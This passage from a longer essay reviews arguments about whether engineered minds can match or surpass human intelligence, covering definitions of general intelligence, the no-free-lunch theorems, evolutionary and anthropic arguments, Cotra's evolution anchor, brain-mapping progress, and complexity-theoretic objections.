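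The Legg-Hutter score measures *universal intelligence*, the ability to do well in every computable environment. Hassabis uses *general intelligence* in a weaker sense, to describe a system that can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks human brains and today's large AI models come close to this, though he accepts that any finite system has to specialize to some degree.

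LeCun and three colleagues responded in February 2026 with *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), arguing that people are neither universal nor general. Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best chess player in history. They say he is good only by human standards, because it is not particularly hard to write a program that plays much better. LeCun thinks people play worse because they have too little memory to search through the possible moves.

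Hassabis finds it more remarkable that people invented chess, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. A human without tools plays chess poorly compared with a computer, but humanity found a way to play superb chess by writing the programs that beat Carlsen. Whether this makes people general depends on whether their tools count. If Carlsen loses mainly because he lacks speed and memory, his losses do not refute Hassabis, whose definition allows the learner as much time and memory as it needs.

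Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited time and memory, and can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of possible functions. This is true of every physical machine. For example, a grid of 300 squares, each black or white, can form 2^300 pictures, or about 2 × 10^90. A completely patternless rule for sorting them into two groups would need a separate answer for each picture, which is more answers than there are atoms in the observable universe. No possible mind could store that rule, so humans' inability to store it does not make them narrow compared with other minds.

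LeCun's group proposes aiming for what it calls superhuman adaptable intelligence, a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything humans can do and can also learn useful tasks that humans cannot do. The group would measure it by how fast it learns new skills. They leave "useful" undefined, and many people would call such a system generally intelligent anyway. If humans are narrow specialists, evolution would have left many useful kinds of thinking unexplored, which supports premise 2.

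The two sides also differed little over the AI systems of the time. Fortune (2026) reported from Davos in January that Hassabis considered them "nowhere near" human-level general intelligence.

### Many dimensions of intelligence

Kelly objects to measuring intelligence on a single scale. Squirrels can remember where they buried thousands of acorns, and nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence. He concludes that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, and expects machines to think differently from people without being superior to them.

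Kelly's examples show that many pairs of minds have no clear order, but they leave open whether some pairs do. A mind that was at least as good as a human at every task, and better at some, would be smarter on any reasonable way of combining the tasks. Kelly doubts that such a mind could exist, because engineers cannot improve everything at once. That is often true when resources are fixed, as with the folding bicycle, but a machine can have far more memory and power than a brain. It can also contain many specialized systems and choose between them. Kelly observes that machines as a class beat people at every physical feat, although no single machine does. A mind in a data centre could combine its specialized systems much more easily than a factory could combine a crane with a racing car.

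François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, extended this objection to the environment in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that a brain is only one part of intelligence, along with a body, an upbringing and a civilization. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for more than a few days. Like Henrich, he attributes most of what people can do to their culture, so he expects that improving the brain alone would soon run into another bottleneck.

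The octopus example shows that a brain relies on having roughly the body it evolved with. But people also adapt very well to their surroundings. Blind people read with their fingertips, and pilots learn to control wings. An engineer could improve a machine's sensors, tools and training along with its processor. Chollet's point still matters for the pace of progress, because improving one part helps less and less if the others stay the same.

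### What the no-free-lunch theorems show

Chollet and LeCun's group both appeal to the *no-free-lunch theorems*, which David Wolpert and William Macready published for search methods in 1997. Take any two methods, *a* and *b*, that look for good solutions by trying one option after another without repeats. Let *d<sub>m</sub>* be a particular series of results after *m* tries. Then

$$\sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, a) = \sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, b)$$

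where *f* runs over every possible way of assigning scores to the options. Over all conceivable problems, counted equally, a clever method does no better than a stupid one.

A related theorem by Wolpert covers prediction. Suppose each day is either sunny or rainy, and all eight three-day sequences are equally likely. After two sunny days, only two sequences are still possible, one ending in sun and the other in rain. A forecaster who expects the sun to continue is right half the time, and so is one who expects it to stop.

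Real weather is not like this, because sunny days tend to follow sunny days. The theorems show that a learner can do well only if its assumptions suit the problems it faces, so no mind could be the best at every conceivable problem. They do not establish how much better than humans a mind could be at the problems that actually occur. Averaged over all the problems the theorems count, a physicist does no better than a goldfish, since most of those problems have no pattern. The Legg-Hutter score avoids this by giving simple tasks more weight, so some agents score higher than others.

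Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system that spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so it should perform worse than a system that concentrates on a few. This assumes that learning one task does little to help with another, but a student who learns algebra for physics can use it again in economics. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning one task can help with related ones, but point out that it can interfere with unrelated ones.

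A good test of the specialization account is to measure how often learning one task improves performance on another. The account would gain support if narrow systems kept beating broad ones built with the same resources at the tasks the narrow systems were designed for. Goldfeder and colleagues prefer the example of AlphaFold, a system built specifically to predict the shapes of proteins. Language is an example against the account, because broadly trained language models have replaced many of the separate programs that people once wrote for translating, summarizing and answering questions.

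## What the evolution of intelligence shows about the difficulty of building it

Natural selection produced the human brain, and Moravec and Chalmers took this as evidence that engineers can build something equal to it. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) asked how good that evidence is. By human-level AI they mean systems that match or exceed people in virtually every domain of interest. They don't expect machines to perform at exactly the human level in every domain, because software already beats people in many.

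### Two arguments from evolution

Their *argument from problem difficulty* has four steps:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, human intelligence is not very hard for evolution to produce.
3. If it is not very hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before long.

Shulman and Bostrom accept step 1 and are willing to grant step 4, so the argument depends on steps 2 and 3. They point out that support for step 3 has to come from outside the argument. A reader needs some confidence in engineers to have any reason to accept it, but one with unlimited confidence in them doesn't need evolution as evidence.

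In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman defends step 3 by treating evolution as an upper bound on difficulty. Engineers can plan and use theory, and they have achieved supersonic flight and nuclear fission, which evolution never did. But they cannot build a bird or an oak, so step 3 is not a general law, though it may be true of intelligence.

The *argument from evolutionary algorithms* keeps the first two steps. Its next premise is that people will soon have computers fast enough to repeat the relevant part of natural selection artificially, much as Thompson evolved his circuits but on a vastly larger scale. This version relies much less on human ingenuity but requires a great deal of computing power.

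Both arguments apply only up to human-level intelligence. Evolution has never produced a general intelligence greater than ours, so its record puts no upper limit on how hard one would be to build. Even if both arguments are correct, showing that engineered minds can surpass human cognition requires a separate argument.

### Why observers always find that intelligence evolved

Evolution's success on this one planet does not establish step 2, because even if intelligence were extremely hard to evolve, everyone able to ask about it would live on a planet where it had evolved. This is an *observation selection effect*, a bias in evidence that arises because only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them. The effect does not apply to sonar, since we could exist whether or not sonar had evolved. Finding it in bats and dolphins is therefore good evidence that it is not extremely hard to evolve.

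Shulman and Bostrom make the problem vivid with a scenario they call Hard Intelligence, in which only one in 10^1000 planets with life ever produces human-level intelligence. In the rival scenario, Non-hard Intelligence, most of them do. Every civilization in either scenario will look back and find that evolution produced its ancestors. (Hard Intelligence requires a universe vastly larger than the part we can see, which many cosmologists think possible.)

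Philosophers have not settled how to reason about such cases. Shulman and Bostrom introduce the two main approaches with a thought experiment, God's Coin Toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. Each person has a numbered room and cannot see the other people. One of them, who knows all this, learns that her room number is ten or lower. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

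Under the *self-sampling assumption*, she should reason as if she were a random member of some group of observers, here all the people God created. She was certain to be in one of the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but had only a 1% chance of it if the coin landed tails. The probability of heads is therefore

$$\frac{\tfrac12 \times 1}{\tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times 0.01} = \frac{100}{101} \approx 99\%$$

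The *self-indication assumption* adds that her existence is itself evidence that many people exist. Before she looks at the number, tails is 100 times as likely as heads, because it creates 100 times as many people. Learning that the number is low then favours heads by a factor of 100, and the two effects cancel out:

| | Chance of heads before she sees her number | Chance of heads after |
|---|---|---|
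| Self-sampling alone | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| With self-indication | 1/101 | 1/2 |

The two assumptions differ just as sharply when applied to evolution. Under self-sampling, if the group is all evolved intelligent beings, every member comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, whichever scenario is true. Our own evolution is therefore not evidence for either scenario, and someone who gave Hard Intelligence a 30% chance beforehand should still give it 30%.

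Under self-indication, Non-hard Intelligence gains a factor of 10^1000 over Hard Intelligence, because it predicts 10^1000 times as many observers like us. Even if all other evidence made Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion times as likely as Non-hard Intelligence, the odds against Hard Intelligence would still be 10^976 to one.

This apparently strong support for step 2 comes almost entirely from the assumption rather than from biology. The assumption also has consequences that many people reject. For example, anyone who gives even a tiny chance to a universe with infinitely many observers like us has to conclude that such a universe is certain. Shulman and Bostrom therefore ask what the biological record shows under self-sampling alone.

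### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Intelligent observers will always find that everything their intelligence required evolved at least once among their own ancestors, however unlikely that was. This selection effect does not guarantee that they will find similar abilities in animals outside that lineage, so those animals can still provide evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. The ancestors of elephants separated from ours about 100 million years ago, and those of crows about 300 million years ago. A crow called Betty, with no training, bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

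It seems, then, that evolution can get from a worm with simple nerves to complex learning and tool use without extraordinary luck. Shulman concludes that one of the following must be true:

- Human-level intelligence is also fairly easy to evolve from there.
- There is a very unlikely step between animals like these and humans.
- The worm's nervous system was itself a very unlikely product, unusually easy to extend into a clever brain.

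Eyes evolved separately in many lineages, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which their common ancestor already had. Intelligence could likewise depend on some obscure feature of early neurons, one far harder to evolve than opsins. Shulman and Bostrom say that nervous systems evolved only once, which fits this possibility. Some biologists have since argued from the genes of comb jellies that nervous systems evolved twice, which would make their origin seem less improbable. Even if early neurons were very unlikely to evolve, engineers can study living neurons and copy whatever matters.

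A very unlikely step just before humans would be worse news for engineers, because a machine as clever as a crow might then still be far from human intelligence. Chess programs, for example, beat every person at chess, but their methods don't carry over to other kinds of thinking. The absence of any other living species at the human level is weak evidence that the last step is hard, because the first species to get there takes over the niche and may drive its rivals to extinction, as some researchers think our ancestors did to the Neanderthals.

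### What the timing suggests

The Earth formed about 4.5 billion years ago and will probably become too hot for life in about another billion, so humans appeared roughly four-fifths of the way through its habitable period. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued from this timing that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than planets like ours stay habitable, so most of them never produce it. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than it did here, most observers would find themselves on younger planets. It would also be an odd coincidence if evolving intelligence usually took about as long as a star like the Sun lasts, since the two processes are unrelated.

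This counts against intelligence being very easy to evolve. But Carter's model also limits how hard it can have been. A *hard step* in the model is a necessary change with an expected waiting time longer than the planet's habitable period. The economist Robin Hanson compared such steps to locks a burglar must pick by trial and error. Suppose the burglar has one hour to pick five locks that take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, and we hear only about successes. In one successful run, the three hardest locks took 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. A lock that takes 100 hours on average is about equally likely to open at any moment of the hour, so in successful runs it looks no harder than the lock that averages one hour.

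The chance of completing *n* hard steps by time *t* grows as *t<sup>n</sup>*. Among the planets that succeed, the share that do so within the first fraction *x* of their habitable period is therefore

$$x^n$$

With *x* at 0.8, as on Earth, the share is 21% for seven steps, about 1% for twenty, and about two in ten billion for a hundred. Our ancestors could therefore have passed a few hard steps by luck, but not hundreds. Carter at first proposed only one or two, because he expected the Earth to remain habitable for several billion more years. Later estimates of that time were shorter, which allows for more hard steps, and he raised his number to five or six in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007).

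In the model, hard steps also tend to be far apart in time. If there were seven and the last produced humans, each of the other six was about equally likely to occur at any time in the previous 4.5 billion years. The chance that any of those six occurred within the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees is about 6 × 6/4,500, or 0.8%. A single hard step between apes and humans is therefore still possible, but a series of them is very unlikely.

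According to *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), biologists have used the same mathematics since 1953 to model cancer, with mutations as the steps. The paper also describes *try-once* steps, which happen either at the first opportunity or never. These steps don't count toward *n*, so a planet could have passed one at odds of a billion to one without any effect on its timing. Shulman and Bostrom give an example in which the first nervous system to evolve permanently occupies every niche, and only a few designs can ever lead to human-level intelligence. We can't rule out such a case from the timing of evolution. Engineers, however, can abandon an unsuccessful design and try another.

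### Whether there were any hard steps

*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, by Daniel Mills and three colleagues, proposes that there may have been no hard steps. The usual candidates are the origin of life, oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. They look improbable because each seems to have happened only once.

Mills and his colleagues give other reasons why an evolutionary step might appear to have happened only once. Other lineages may have made the same change and died out without leaving recognisable fossils. The first organisms to make the change may have taken all the food and space. They may also have destroyed the conditions needed for it to happen again. Photosynthetic microbes, for example, filled the air with oxygen, and life probably began without oxygen.

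Carter said it was hard to think of a reason why intelligence should have arrived so late if it was easy to evolve. Mills and his colleagues suggest that it could not evolve until the environment was suitable. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need at least 53 to 59% of today's oxygen level. The air has reliably contained that much for only about the last 400 million years, or 9% of the Earth's history. If this delay explains why we arrived so late, Carter's argument that intelligence is improbable fails.

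They do not claim to have refuted the older model. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* defends it, partly because it offers the simplest explanation of why we see no sign of intelligent life elsewhere. Telescopes may eventually help settle the question. Centauri Dreams points out that if there are no hard steps, astronomers should find planets with atmospheres matching every stage of Earth's history.

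Either answer is compatible with step 2. If Mills and his colleagues are right, evolution needed suitable conditions more than luck, and an engineer doesn't have to wait for oxygen to build up. Their account may also tighten the limit on the number of recent hard steps. If the conditions for human life began 400 million years ago and will last another billion years, humans arrived about 29% of the way through that period. If three hard steps had to happen within it, only about 2% of the planets that completed them in time would have done so this early (0.286³).

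### The computing power needed to replay evolution

The argument from evolutionary algorithms also needs an estimate of the computing needed to repeat evolution. Shulman and Bostrom leave out everything before nervous systems, because a computer runs on electricity and programmers don't have to reinvent the chemistry of the cell. They count neurons because judging whether one brain is better than another probably requires simulating it as it learns and behaves.

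The world has about 10^19 insects. Giving each as many neurons as a fruit fly, 100,000, makes 10^24, and multiplying by ten covers all other animals. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, a computer would have to simulate these 10^25 neurons a billion times faster than they work in nature. If one neuron takes *c* operations per second of its life, the computer needs

$$10^{25} \times 10^{9} \times c = 10^{34}\,c\ \text{FLOPS}$$

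Their sources give a wide range for *c*:

| Detail of the simulation | *c*, in FLOPS per neuron | Computer needed, in FLOPS |
|---|---|---|
| Whole groups of neurons, in simplified form | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 |
| Very simple single neurons | 1,000 | 10^37 |
| Electrically realistic neurons | 1.2 million | 10^40 |
| Neurons divided into many compartments | about 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 |

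Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10^31 to 10^44 FLOPS. The upper end follows from their inputs, but the lower end should be 10^34. At 10^31 FLOPS, the computer could perform only one operation per neuron for every 17 minutes of the neuron's life.

The difference affects their conclusion that even a century of hardware progress would not be enough, starting from the fastest computer of the time, at 10^16 FLOPS. At their rate of a factor of ten every 6.7 years, a century adds 15 orders of magnitude, for a total of about 10^31 FLOPS. That would just about reach the printed figure of 10^31 but fall three orders of magnitude short of the corrected 10^34, so the corrected figure better supports their conclusion.

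A programmer could evolve intelligence more efficiently than nature did by selecting for it alone, with a series of gradually harder tests. Much of natural selection favored other traits, such as immunity to parasites, and in dangerous places many animals died too young to benefit from learning. Shulman and Bostrom think the gain in efficiency could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude and see no good way to narrow this down. They conclude that the argument from evolutionary algorithms probably fails unless the gain is enormous, which leaves the argument from problem difficulty.

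### The evolution anchor

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used a similar estimate for a forecast of transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as large an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. She worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk. Her method was to estimate how many operations it would take to train such a system and then ask when someone could afford them. Since nobody knows the number, she used six biological comparisons, which she called anchors. (FLOP without the S is a total number of operations, not a rate.)

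The *evolution anchor* is the total computation of all the nervous systems in our evolutionary past. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, set out the calculation:

$$10^{16}\ \text{seconds} \times 10^{21}\ \text{animals} \times 10^{4}\ \text{FLOPS each} = 10^{41}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Cotra assumed roughly ten thousand FLOPS for a nematode, a tiny worm. Her result is close to the least demanding case in the table above, since a computer running at 10^34 FLOPS for a year performs about 3 × 10^41 operations.

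Cotra gave the evolution anchor a weight of only 10%. She relied more on estimates based on present-day neural networks, which had medians between 10^31 and 10^38 FLOP. She used the evolution anchor as a soft upper bound, reasoning that methods people devise should be at least as efficient as natural selection. Karnofsky's *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* similarly defended the whole approach as a way to set limits on a forecast.

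Critics doubt that the evolutionary anchor is a real upper bound. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, objected that it counts the computation done by animals' neurons but omits their environment. Animals learned from weather, prey and rivals, and a programmer would have to simulate some version of these. Sempere thought the error might be many orders of magnitude but could not say how many. Ahuja and Schmidt report one estimate of 10^60 FLOP for simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule. Shulman and Bostrom had already considered this objection and thought such detail unnecessary, because an artificial environment designed to select for intelligence would probably do so better than a copy of nature.

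Ahuja and Schmidt tried to set a limit that also covers the environment by estimating how much computation all the sunlight reaching the Earth could have powered. They report 10^45 FLOP if every joule were used at the Landauer limit, and 6 × 10^40 at the efficiency of a human brain. These figures look far too low. The Earth receives about 1.7 × 10^17 watts, or 5 × 10^33 joules in a billion years, which is enough to erase about 10^54 bits at the Landauer limit. Their 10^45 is close to what a single year of sunlight would allow. If a brain performs 10^15 FLOPS, Cotra's central estimate, on 20 watts, then a billion years of sunlight would power about 3 × 10^47 FLOP at the same efficiency. The calculation is therefore no reason to lower Cotra's figure.

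*Biological anchors external review by Jennifer Lin* raises a problem that more computing power would not solve. Nobody knows how to specify a set of possible programs that contains a general intelligence and that a computer can search efficiently. Evolution had such a set in the genes and cells it worked on. Without an equivalent, a search could use 10^41 FLOP and still not find a general intelligence.

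The observation selection effect is a problem here too. If the Earth was extraordinarily lucky, repeating its history once would almost certainly fail to produce intelligence, and a programmer would have to simulate many planets. The 10^41 figure is therefore an upper bound only if step 2 is true.

### The gap between the anchor and real training runs

OpenAI used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train GPT-3 in 2020, and Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 for the largest Llama 3 model in 2024. Developers seldom publish figures for their newest models, but outside estimates for xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, are around 5 × 10^26. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of Cotra's forecast, reports that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, the largest runs of 2026 would use about 2 × 10^27 FLOP.

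That is still about 50 trillion times less than the evolution anchor of 10^41 FLOP. A leading AI chip performs roughly 10^12 operations per joule, so 10^41 FLOP would take about 10^29 joules, more than a hundred million years of the world's present energy use. Replaying evolution neuron by neuron is therefore not a feasible way to build a mind on anything like existing hardware.

Nobody has needed to repeat evolution so far to build capable AI. The 2026 review notes that AI systems can already do many tasks that take people hours. According to the review, Cotra's median date fell as late as the 2050s mainly because she underestimated how fast training methods would improve. She assumed they would become about 30% more efficient each year, but the real figure was about 200%. Her forecast would hardly have changed if she had dropped the evolution anchor and kept only the one based on a human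 brain and tasks of hours or days.

The gap shows that training can produce many human abilities with a tiny fraction of the computation done by our ancestors' nervous systems. We can't infer from it how much more a fully human-level system would require, because the anchor was never an estimate of that. The comparison also favors engineers, because evolution started with worms and had nobody to learn from, while GPT-3 and its successors learned from text that people had already written.

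## The objection that cognition is too poorly understood to improve on

Deutsch and other critics hold that nobody can build a better mind without first understanding the human one. Some think people don't yet have this understanding, and others think people can never have it. Computer scientists have tried to prove that no machine can learn to think like a person from data in any practical amount of time. A more modest objection is that each improvement will be harder to find than the last.

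### The complexity brake

In October 2011 Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published an essay in *MIT Technology Review* called "The Singularity Isn't Near". They were answering the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected machines to far surpass human intelligence by about 2045, an event he called the singularity.

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* sets out Allen and Greaves's argument. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and there are three ways to get the software: understand the brain in detail, copy a brain, or write something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three unlikely by 2045. They argued that scientists who look deeper into natural systems need ever more specialised knowledge and ever more complicated theories, a pattern they called the *complexity brake*. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes them as saying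 that closer study of the brain keeps turning up more variation among neurons.

Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* reports an argument that copying a brain would not avoid the need to understand cognition. By analogy, a programmer with a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy still can't simulate its flight without knowing how the parts work together.

*Kurzweil responds* (Kurzweil, 2011) complains that Allen appeared not to have read the book he was criticising. Kurzweil's main argument about the brain is that its design must be simpler than it looks, because it has to fit in the genome. He estimated that the genome holds about 50 million bytes of information after compression. A brain has roughly 10^14 synapses, and listing them at one byte each would take two million times as much. The genome therefore can't specify each connection and must instead describe a smaller number of patterns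 that repeat many times. Kurzweil thought scientists could learn those patterns.

PZ Myers attacked an earlier version of this argument in Freethought Blogs' *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (2010). Neurons of the same type share a general form, but each one is unique, and Myers said that these differences matter and are not in the genome. They arise as the brain grows and learns. This is a serious obstacle to copying a particular person's brain, but less of one to building a machine that learns, because the machine can acquire its own differences from experience.

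Another weakness in Kurzweil's argument is that a short recipe can be hard to find. A password of twenty random characters is short, but nobody can guess it.

He also denied that a slowdown in one line of research would slow progress as a whole. According to Fisher and Severini's *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), he accepts that each technology eventually levels off but expects one that improves faster to take over. Fisher and Severini also describe an early case of such reasoning by the historian Henry Adams, who noticed in 1904 that coal output kept doubling and went on to predict that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

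A similar complaint applies to Allen and Greaves's claim about dates. AI Impacts judged that their essay did not give enough evidence that progress would be too slow to meet the 2045 date, since nobody had measured how fast brain science was advancing or how far it had to go.

### A microprocessor as a test of neuroscience

One hope is that better data will let us understand cognition well enough to improve on it. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested this by applying the usual methods of neuroscience to a system that people already understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor. The chip was used in the Apple I computer, and an early Atari game console used an almost identical one. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and traced the connections of its 3,510 main transistors. A simulation built from these connections can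 run *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, which Jonas and Kording treated as three kinds of behaviour.

Neuroscientists often learn what a brain region does by seeing what an animal can't do without it. Jonas and Kording applied this method by disabling the transistors one at a time and checking whether each game still started. Disabling any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any of another 186 stopped only one. Those 186 do simple jobs, such as helping to add two numbers, that happened to matter for only one of the games, but a careless researcher might have concluded that some of them were specific to *Donkey Kong*.

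Other methods also gave results that looked like findings about brains. Some transistors switched on more often when the last dot on the screen had a certain brightness, although they had no direct role in setting it. The average activity of whole areas of the chip had rhythms like brain waves, but these rhythms were only a by-product of the computing. A program that groups parts by how they connect found several types of transistor, though the chip has only one physical type. The most successful method reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, some of which closely followed the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. But none of the methods revealed that the processor fetches an instruction, decodes it, carries it out and fetches the next, which is what an engineering student learns about processors.

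A brain differs from a chip, and Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too freely from one to the other. They also recorded only the first seconds of each game. Programs that use one operation at a time would have given clearer results, but neuroscientists can't isolate operations like that in an animal. Jonas and Kording blame current methods and do not claim the task is impossible. Someone who already knew that processors contain adding circuits could have searched for one.

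The study supports what Allen and Greaves said about understanding but not what they said about copying, since the simulation ran without these methods. Cannon had already argued in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011) that people can scan and simulate systems they don't understand. But the simulation worked because engineers knew exactly what a single transistor does. People who copy a brain could therefore do without a theory of the whole brain, but they would still need to know how its parts behave.

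The simulated chip ran at about a thousandth of the real chip's speed, but a fast enough computer could run the same simulation faster than the real chip. This would improve the processor's speed without changing its design or requiring anyone to learn anything new about it.

A small team designed the chip in a few years, so a system can be much harder to explain from the outside than to build.

### Brain maps and emulations in 2025 and 2026

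A *connectome* is a complete wiring diagram of a nervous system, and a *brain emulation* is a simulation of a brain detailed enough to behave like the original. Biologists have had a nearly complete connectome of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, since 1986. Forty years later, nobody has a simulation that reproduces everything the worm does.

In 2023, Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues activated neurons in the worm C. elegans one by one with light and measured how the others responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs. The responses often differed from what the wiring predicted, partly because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they have no direct connection to.

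Work on the fruit fly has moved faster. In October 2024 the large FlyWire collaboration published the connectome of an adult female's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Maps released in 2025 added the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated the whole brain using very simple neurons that all followed the same rule. The model correctly predicted which neurons respond to sugar and which trigger feeding. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a model of this kind to a simulated body that could walk, groom and feed. The brain map it used doesn't include the nerve cord, which handles much of the leg control, so other software supplied the leg movements.

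The best map of mouse brain wiring covers a cubic millimetre of the visual cortex. The MICrONS project published it in April 2025. The map contains about 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses, and the project also recorded the activity of some 75,000 of the neurons while the mouse watched videos. A whole mouse brain is about 500 times as large. Late in 2025, researchers in Japan and at the Allen Institute in Seattle simulated almost ten million neurons of mouse cortex on a supercomputer, but they had to estimate the wiring from averages.

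A wiring diagram leaves out how strongly each synapse acts, how each neuron responds to its inputs, and how both change with learning, mood or hunger. In 2025, Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar found that simulated networks with identical wiring could behave quite differently, but that recording a small share of the neurons was often enough to predict the activity of the rest. This gives some hope that measurement can fill the gaps. But a human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's, and the evidence so far supports Allen and Greaves's view that copying a human brain would take a long time.

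### Problems that may be closed to human minds

The objection that we don't yet understand cognition is much weaker than the objection that we never will. In "Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?" (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn argued that human minds can never solve some problems, just as a monkey can never grasp the idea of an electron. He called a mind *cognitively closed* to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property.

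McGinn thought humans cannot understand whatever property of the brain produces consciousness. People know their own experiences by introspection, but they learn nothing about brain tissue that way. They observe brain tissue through the senses, which show only objects in space. He argued that neither introspection nor the senses can reveal the link between experience and brain tissue, and that no theory people could build from these sources would identify it.

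The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that a monkey can't ask about electrons, whereas people can ask about consciousness and may be able to recognise an answer. A simpler reply for engineers is that McGinn was writing about consciousness, not reasoning or memory. A machine could prove theorems better than any mathematician even if nobody ever found out whether it was conscious. McGinn also believed that the missing property is natural, so evolution must have produced it without understanding it.

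If McGinn is right, we also have more reason to think a mind could surpass human cognition, because one that forms concepts differently might grasp what people can't. His view conflicts with Deutsch's claim that people can understand anything that can be explained, so a critic can't consistently rely on both.

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith make a broader claim in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). Their argument runs roughly as follows:

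1. A machine with human-level general intelligence would have to emulate the human mind and brain.
2. The mind and brain form a complex system, whose parts keep changing how they interact and whose behaviour depends on context.
3. Nobody can model such a system well enough mathematically. The equations are too hard to write down or solve, and statistics works only if past samples represent the future, which is not true of a system that keeps changing.
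4. Computers can run only mathematical models, so no computer can have such intelligence.

Conversation is one of their main examples. A remark's meaning depends on who makes it, where, and what the speakers have said before, so no collection of past conversations can be a fair sample of future ones.

Step 3 sets too strict a standard for a model. The weather is a complex system, and no one can forecast whether it will rain on a given afternoon two months ahead, but a good climate model still produces realistic storms. Similarly, an emulated person would need to think as a person plausibly might, but it wouldn't need to match anyone's thoughts second by second. Step 1 is also doubtful, because an engineered mind may not have to emulate a brain, just as an aircraft doesn't have to emulate a bird.

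Recent evidence also counts against the example. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat by text for five minutes with a person and a program at once. When the language model GPT-4.5 was told to play a particular character, judges took it for the human 73% of the time. Five minutes is short, and imitating a person is not the same as having a person's intelligence. But the model had learned from past text and handled new conversations, which is hard to reconcile with Landgrebe and Smith's claim about samples.

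### A theorem about learning from data

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, offer a mathematical proof. They imagine an engineer who can draw as many examples of human behaviour as she likes and use any learning method. Each example pairs a situation *s* with something a person might do in it. Her task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program *A*, no longer than a given length, that satisfies

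$$\Pr_{s}\big[A(s)\in B_s\big]\ \ge\ \frac{|B_s|}{|B|}+\epsilon(n)$$

Here *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, *B<sub>s</sub>* is the set of behaviours that would be human-like in situation *s*, and *n* is the size of the situation's description. The fraction is the chance that a random choice would be human-like, so the program only has to beat random guessing by a margin ε. The margin can be small if it shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/*n*. The engineer's method may also fail most of the time, as long as its chance of success shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/*n*.

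The proof is a *reduction*. It shows that a fast solution to one problem would give a fast solution to another that is known to be hard. The hard problem is telling apart two sources of labelled data, one where a short program predicts every label and one where no short program does noticeably better than chance. If the engineer had a fast method for AI-by-Learning, she could treat the data as situations and the labels as behaviours, run her method, and test the resulting program on fresh data. If the program beat chance, the source would have to be the predictable one. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that a fast way of telling such sources apart would also solve a huge family of problems quickly, and nearly all computer scientists believe that no method can do that.

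Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that creating human-like cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable" and that any systems built in the short run are "at best decoys".

Guerzhoy (2024) replies in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the data. It allows the examples to come from almost any source for which a suitable program exists, and some of those sources are as hard to predict as the output of a good cipher. Nobody has shown that human behaviour is one of the hard sources. A notice in Neerlandistiek (2024) of a talk by van Rooij includes the condition that the result holds "without additional assumptions on the class of models".

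The objection seems decisive because nothing in the formal problem is specific to people. If *s* were a picture of a handwritten digit and *B<sub>s</sub>* contained only the right answer, the same proof would imply that learning to read postcodes is intractable, but machines have read them for decades.

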